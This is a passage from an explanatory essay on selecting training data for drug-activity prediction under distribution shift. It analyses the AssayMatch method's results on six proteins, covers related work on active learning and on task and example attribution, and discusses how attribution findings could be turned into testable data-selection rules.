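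The chemists learn more from each label when they use it to compare two finished models. If a model trained on the whole pool and one trained on selected data give the same yes-or-no answer for 270 of the 300 candidates, those 270 cannot affect which is more accurate. On each of the other 30, exactly one model is right. Testing all 30 would settle the comparison, and testing a random ten would give some evidence. If the models were equally good on the 30, the selected-data model would be right on eight or more of those ten only about 2.5% of the time.

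In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that may return several plausible labels and must include the correct one at a stated rate within every class. They prove that determining how cautious such a classifier must be generally requires labelled target examples, even with labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target inputs. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the correct label is included 90% of the time for actives and for inactives, their procedure needs at least 42 measured molecules of each kind. With fewer of either kind, it includes that kind's label for every molecule, so the guarantee holds but the label's inclusion is uninformative. If 45% of the candidates are active, the chemists would have to test about 93 at random to expect 42 actives. Halving the error in the classifier's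 thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

The chemists can also choose the tests that will improve the model most. *Active Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Su, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) ranks unlabelled target examples by their importance weight times the entropy of the model's prediction. This favours examples that are rare in the old data and whose predictions are uncertain. The paper reports that object detection with 50 labelled street scenes improved by 6% over fine-tuning the model on labelled target images.

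With this rule, a candidate with a weight of 4 and a prediction of 0.5 scores 2.8, while one with the same weight and a prediction of 0.99 scores only 0.2. If the second molecule is inactive, its prediction is the more serious error, but the chemists would probably never test it. They should therefore choose some of their tests at random.

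## Learning from past tasks which data will help a new one

The chemists have the new assay's written protocol before they have any of its results. They also have descriptions and measurements from many old assays. From these they can work out which assays help predict one another, and which differences in wording separate the helpful pairs from the rest. If the same differences matter for the new assay, the chemists can use its description to rank the old ones. Fan and Barzilay built AssayMatch on this idea.

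### Why matching the recorded conditions is not enough

The chemists could instead pool only assays whose recorded conditions match. Landrum and Riniker tested such matching rules on IC50 values that two ChEMBL assays reported for the same compound and protein. Without the rules, 64% of the pairs of values differed by more than a factor of two. Even when compounds were simply labeled active or inactive at 1 micromolar, the two assays' labels had a correlation of only 0.57, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

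When nearly all of ChEMBL's recorded details had to match, the correlation rose to 0.87 and the share of pairs that differed more than tenfold fell from 27% to 13%. This requirement also discarded almost 99% of the data.

Assays whose recorded details match can still give conflicting results. For Ki, a measure of how tightly a compound binds to a protein, the strict rules did not improve agreement at first. Many of the conflicts came from 32 assays on one enzyme, reported in papers with the same corresponding author. Landrum and Riniker could confirm the problem only after going back to the original papers.

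Very few pairs of assays share any molecules, so the more direct method, comparing their shared molecules, is rarely possible. Attribution can still relate two assays that share none, because when a model trains on both, each assay affects the model's predictions for the other through the chemical features their molecules have in common.

### From TRAK scores to a ranking of assays

AssayMatch has six steps.

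1. Pool all the labelled training assays for one protein and use TRAK, which estimates the effect of training examples from gradients, to score each pair of molecules. A positive score means that training on one molecule helps the model predict the other.
2. Average these scores over all pairs of molecules from two assays, A and B. The result estimates how much A helps predict B.
3. Turn each assay's description into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers from one of Google's Gemini models.
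4. Train a small neural network to adjust the embeddings so that each assay lies closer to the assays that help predict it.
5. Adjust the new assay's embedding with the same network, multiply it entry by entry with the adjusted embedding of each old assay, and add up the products. This sum, the dot product, is the old assay's score.
6. Take whole assays from the top of the ranking until the training set reaches the chosen size.

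TRAK needs labels for both molecules in a pair, but these labels all come from old assays. The only input from the new assay is its description.

Step 2 averages the scores, so it measures an assay's benefit per molecule. An assay of five molecules with an average score of 0.2 ranks above one of 500 molecules with an average of 0.1, although the larger assay would probably help more in total. This makes sense if the size of the training set is fixed, because the small assay takes up little of it.

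Step 4 works with three assays at a time. For an anchor assay, Fan and Barzilay rank all the others by how much they help predict it. They call the top half of this ranking positive and the bottom half negative. The network then learns from triplets of an anchor, a positive and a negative assay by lowering the loss

max(0, distance to the positive − distance to the negative + 0.1)

If the positive assay is 0.30 from the anchor and the negative one is 0.25 from it, the loss is 0.15. The loss falls to zero once the negative assay is at least 0.1 further from the anchor than the positive one.

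Splitting the ranking in half ignores whether the scores are above or below zero. If only 30 of 100 old assays help predict the anchor, the positive half contains 20 that do not. If 70 help, 20 of those end up in the negative half. The network can therefore learn which assays are better than others, but not where in the ranking the harmful ones begin.

### How much the tuning added

Fan and Barzilay tested AssayMatch on IC50 data for six proteins. For each protein, they put 90% of the distinct assay descriptions in the training pool and drew ten test assays from the rest. AssayMatch chose a separate training set for every test assay, with sizes starting at 10% of the pool. They repeated this for 15 random splits, with five runs per split.

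Two kinds of model were trained to predict whether a molecule's IC50 is below 1 micromolar. Chemprop takes a graph of the molecule's atoms and bonds as input, and SMILES Transformer takes the structure written as a line of text. Both used their default settings because there was no validation set for tuning them.

The accuracy measure was AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random active molecule above a random inactive one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the average AUROC over all training-set sizes. "Untuned" means ranking by the original embeddings, without steps 1, 2 and 4.

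| Protein | Chemprop: AssayMatch | Chemprop: untuned | Chemprop: random | SMILES Transformer: AssayMatch | SMILES Transformer: untuned | SMILES Transformer: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP3A4 (CHEMBL340) | 74.04 | 74.03 | 71.79 | 68.03 | 66.73 | 64.06 |
| hERG (CHEMBL240) | 72.76 | 73.32 | 72.62 | 69.23 | 68.03 | 66.24 |
| EGFR (CHEMBL203) | 81.18 | 77.83 | 78.59 | 76.35 | 74.57 | 74.34 |
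| Acetylcholinesterase (CHEMBL220) | 73.82 | 75.68 | 71.71 | 71.00 | 71.54 | 69.02 |
| HIV-1 reverse transcriptase (CHEMBL247) | 74.92 | 73.45 | 70.44 | 69.51 | 68.95 | 67.48 |
| VEGFR2 (CHEMBL279) | 71.09 | 70.40 | 66.94 | 63.43 | 61.99 | 61.09 |
| Average | 74.63 | 74.12 | 72.02 | 69.59 | 68.64 | 67.03 |

AssayMatch did better than the untuned embeddings in 9 of the 12 combinations of protein and model, though in one of the 9 the margin was 0.01. Most of its lead over random choice came from the embeddings before they were tuned with attribution. With Chemprop, the untuned embeddings beat random choice by 2.10 points, and tuning added 0.51. With SMILES Transformer, they beat it by 1.61 points, and tuning added 0.95.

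The average gain with Chemprop also depends on one protein, EGFR. Over the other five, the average is 73.33 with tuning and 73.38 without. On EGFR, the untuned embeddings did worse than random choice, so similar wording seems to have been a poor way to choose data there, and tuning corrected this. The gain with SMILES Transformer is spread more evenly across the proteins and is 0.79 points when EGFR is left out.

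Fan and Barzilay report that both average gains over the untuned embeddings are statistically significant. But the 15 splits reuse the same assays, so their results are not independent and the tests probably overstate the certainty.

On acetylcholinesterase, tuning made the results worse with both models. The original embeddings agreed with the TRAK scores more closely for this protein than for any other, so tuning had little to correct. On hERG, where they agreed least, tuning did not improve that agreement much.

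The experiment also included a method that selected training data by expert labels. The labels come from the BioAssay Ontology, a controlled vocabulary that experts use to classify assays by features such as design and detection technology. Training on all old assays with the same label as the test assay used 51.1% of the pool on average, while AssayMatch reached the same AUROC with 30% to 40%.

### How much of the pool to keep

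The area under the learning curve gives as much weight to small training sets as to large ones. AssayMatch beat random selection by the most, more than five points, when the models could use only 10% or 20% of the pool. The chemists already own their old data and could train on all of it, so they need to know whether leaving some out would give them a better model.

On average, dropping the lowest-ranked 10% to 20% of the data gave a higher AUROC than training on everything, with a best result of 78.58 for Chemprop and 71.85 for SMILES Transformer. Tuning the embeddings mattered more at these sizes than the averages in the table suggest, because the untuned embeddings did no better than random choice.

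But Fan and Barzilay found this range from results on the test assays, which requires labels for those assays. The chemists would have to choose a cut-off beforehand. They could treat each old assay in turn as if it were new, tune the embeddings without it, and use the cut-off that works best on average.

### Scoring ten assays together

Fan and Barzilay calculated one AUROC from the pooled predictions for all ten test assays. A model can score well on this measure if it distinguishes assays with many actives from those with few, even if it cannot rank the molecules within any assay. Suppose one test assay has 90 actives among 100 molecules and another has 10 among 100. A model that scores every molecule by the share of actives in its assay has an AUROC of 50% within each assay but 90% when the predictions are pooled.

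This is a serious concern with real data. According to *Assay-Based Machine Learning* (2025), ChEMBL measurements cluster by assay, and predicting an assay's mean activity for all its compounds works surprisingly well. AssayMatch trains a separate model for each test assay. If the old assays it selects have a similar share of actives to the test assay, the pooled AUROC could rise even if the models don't rank molecules within an assay any better. Chemists need that ranking to decide which candidates to test first.

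The preprint recommends keeping each assay entirely on one side of the split, as Fan and Barzilay did, and scoring the rankings within each assay. It also offers an alternative to deleting data, which is to train models to rank compounds from the same assay. These models did better than models that predicted IC50 values, most clearly on lightly curated data. If an old assay overestimates every potency by the same factor, its ranking is still correct and the model can learn from it. Ranking doesn't help when a change of protocol alters the order of the compounds, as it did for the dengue protease inhibitors.

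### The same-distribution assumption for whole assays

AssayMatch applies the same-distribution assumption to assays instead of examples, so it relies on the new assay coming from the same distribution as the old ones. A random split of the descriptions guaranteed this in the experiments, so the results do not show what happens when the assumption fails.

This assumption is more plausible for many new assays. A new protocol may match none of the old ones but combine a familiar buffer, temperature and detection method in a new way. The old assays can show which of these differences matter. If the new protocol uses a detection method that none of the old assays used, AssayMatch will still produce a ranking, but the old data contain no evidence about whether the ranking is right.

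AssayMatch could also help choose between Alder and Birch, the two laboratories that label every molecule differently, a choice that can't be made from the structures alone. This would work only if the laboratories' descriptions differed in a way that had mattered among earlier assays. If the descriptions were identical, both laboratories' data would get the same score.

Even when the assumption holds, it supports good results on average over many new assays, not for any particular one. The assumption also means that the number of assays limits what the network can learn. A pool of 20 assays gives 20 anchors, each with 9 positive and 10 negative assays. This makes 1,800 triplets, but they still describe only 20 protocols. Fan and Barzilay therefore consider the method best suited to proteins with many assay descriptions, such as CYP3A4, which has far more than most laboratories could collect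 on one enzyme.

The random split may have made the test easier than the chemists' problem. Fan and Barzilay grouped assays by exact wording, so descriptions that differed only in saying "30 min" or "30 minutes" would count as different and could end up on opposite sides of the split. Assays from the same paper could also be separated. Landrum and Riniker note that when a paper reports several IC50 assays on one protein, the assays usually differ in their conditions or in the variant of the protein. Their descriptions may otherwise be nearly identical, and their molecules may belong to the same chemical series.

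A test assay with such a closely related assay in the pool is easier to match than one from a laboratory with no earlier work on the enzyme. Holding out all the assays from a paper would remove this advantage. Holding out every assay that used a certain detection method would be a harder test, and would show how well AssayMatch works on a new kind of protocol.

### What the descriptions leave out

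AssayMatch can use only what the assay descriptions contain, and some, such as "Inhibition of recombinant CYP3A4 (unknown origin)", contain very little. Fan and Barzilay sorted each protein's descriptions into eight clusters and found that assays within a cluster generally helped predict one another more than assays from different clusters did. The clusters with the smallest benefit often consisted of vague descriptions like the CYP3A4 example. Fan and Barzilay suggest adding details from the original papers and patents.

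Where the details are present, the tuning seems to pick up some of them. The pairs of CYP3A4 assays it moved furthest apart had almost the same wording but different conditions, especially timing. This is chemically plausible, since incubation time can change an inhibitor's IC50, depending on how the inhibitor works.

Fan and Barzilay deliberately leave out the molecules, so two old assays with the same protocol get the same score even if only one contains relatives of the candidates. The TRAK scores used for tuning do depend on the molecules, so two assays may appear compatible because they tested similar compounds. The network could then learn the habitual wording of a laboratory that works on one chemical series, instead of a difference in protocol. The chemists could partly compensate by using AssayMatch to choose compatible assays and experimental design to choose molecules within them.

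The dot product gives the same score to A as training data for B and to B as training data for A, even though the benefits can differ. For example, an assay with 500 careful measurements may help predict a small, noisy one much more than the small one helps predict it.

This is only sometimes a problem, because the chemists only compare scores for the same new assay. A generally useful assay can also have an adjusted embedding with larger entries, which can raise its score for many targets. But suppose B is better than C for predicting A, C is better than A for predicting B, and A is better than B for predicting C. If AB is the score of A and B, the correct rankings would require AB > AC, BC > AB and AC > BC, which is impossible. Giving each assay one embedding as a source of training data and another as a target would allow all three rankings.

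### Attribution for whole tasks

Task attribution measures how an entire training task, such as one assay, affects performance on another. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, define the score of a task as

loss on the target after training on all tasks − loss on the target after training on all tasks except this one

A negative score means that the task helps. For a small pool, the chemists could compute these scores by retraining instead of using TRAK. With 20 old assays, they would train 20 models that each leave out one assay and 190 that each leave out two. Comparing the model trained without B to the model trained without A and B shows how A affects predictions for B. These 210 short training runs may be feasible, but 1,000 assays would require about half a million. Retraining is practical mainly when there are too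 few assays to learn much from their descriptions.

AssayMatch scores each assay separately, which can go wrong when the combined effect of several assays differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose one assay overestimates potency and another underestimates it, so their errors partly cancel. The loss is 0.30 with both assays, 0.40 with only one, and 0.28 with neither. Each assay looks helpful because deleting it alone raises the loss by 0.10. Adding these effects would predict a loss of 0.50 after deleting both, but deleting both gives the lowest loss.

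Zhang and colleagues handle such interactions by estimating the target loss for many subsets of the tasks. They predict the loss for a new subset from these estimates, treating subsets as more similar the fewer tasks they differ in. On one arithmetic problem, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the actual results, compared with 0.44 for a model that adds up separate effects and 0.28 for TRAK.

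Choosing whole tasks can also be too coarse. The chemists' fluorescence assays give wrong results for molecules that glow, but their results for other molecules may be usable. *Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each example in one task affects another task. In its models, each task has some parameters of its own, and the tasks influence one another through parameters they share.

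In an artificial problem with ten tasks, they also compared their estimates for whole tasks with the results of retraining without each task. The average rank correlation was between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the target task. Then, in a collection of photographs from three sources, they deleted the individual examples with the worst total effect on all tasks. Accuracy rose from 91.66% to 93.60%, compared with 93.41% for the best competing method. With 20% of the training labels corrupted, it rose from 82.28% to 83.85%, compared with 82.82% for the best competing method.

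Both methods need labelled examples from the target task, so neither could select data for the new assay by itself. Either could replace TRAK in AssayMatch's first step, where every assay has labels. The chemists would still need the descriptions to apply what they learned to the new assay.

### Turning attribution into properties that can be tested

An attribution ranking applies to the pool and the model that produced it. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should use such rankings to identify properties of useful data, then test whether selecting new data by those properties works. They focus on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large collection of text. Once researchers turn a property into a simple filter, they can apply it to new text without computing more attribution scores.

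The paper contains no new experiments but sets out the evidence that each kind of claim needs. The table applies the paper's five questions to AssayMatch.

| Question | Evidence that Matlin and colleagues ask for | Evidence for AssayMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated target and a stated change to the data | TRAK scores between old assays |
| What might explain it? | Inspection of the data, including rival explanations | Timing differs in the pairs that tuning moved furthest apart, but similar molecules might also explain the scores |
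| Does the pattern predict new cases? | Predictions checked on separate data | For held-out assays, the selected training assays had two to three times the TRAK score of random ones |
| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that includes side effects | Higher AUROC than untuned embeddings in 9 of 12 combinations |
| How do the data shape the model's computation? | A separately validated account of the mechanism | None |

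AssayMatch can improve AUROC for reasons unrelated to incubation time. The chemists could test whether incubation time explains the improvement by selecting assays by incubation time alone.

Matlin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with IF-Guide, a method by Coalson and colleagues for making language models less toxic. Deleting the 10% of training documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed common function words, isolated odd words in harmless text and toxic passages. Penalising about 2% of the tokens, chosen to separate the toxic passages from the rest, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Nobody has yet shown that the same property works on a different collection of text.

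Other work on language models also suggests that deleting examples with high influence scores does not always help. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to find fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They intervened on 2.5% of the data in four models. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples had a much larger effect, which also exceeded the effect of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

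If an old result has a large estimated effect on the predictions for the candidates, the chemists could measure that molecule again under the new protocol. This would replace a doubtful label with a correct one from the target distribution, whether the old result had looked helpful or harmful.

Matlin and colleagues also want researchers to count the computation used to find a property. In their proposed test, researchers find the property in one collection of text and try it out on another. Simpler selection methods get the same total computation, including the amount used for discovery, and can use what they save for further training. The proposal fails if properties found through attribution do not beat these methods on the new collection.

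The simpler alternatives to AssayMatch are the untuned embeddings and the BioAssay Ontology labels, neither of which needs TRAK. Computation is probably cheap compared with laboratory work, so the new collection is the more important part of the test for the chemists. They could write down a rule that the tuning suggests, such as matching the incubation time, and apply it to proteins outside the original six. If the rule selected better training data for those proteins than the untuned embeddings did, the chemists would have better grounds for using it on an assay that has no results yet.
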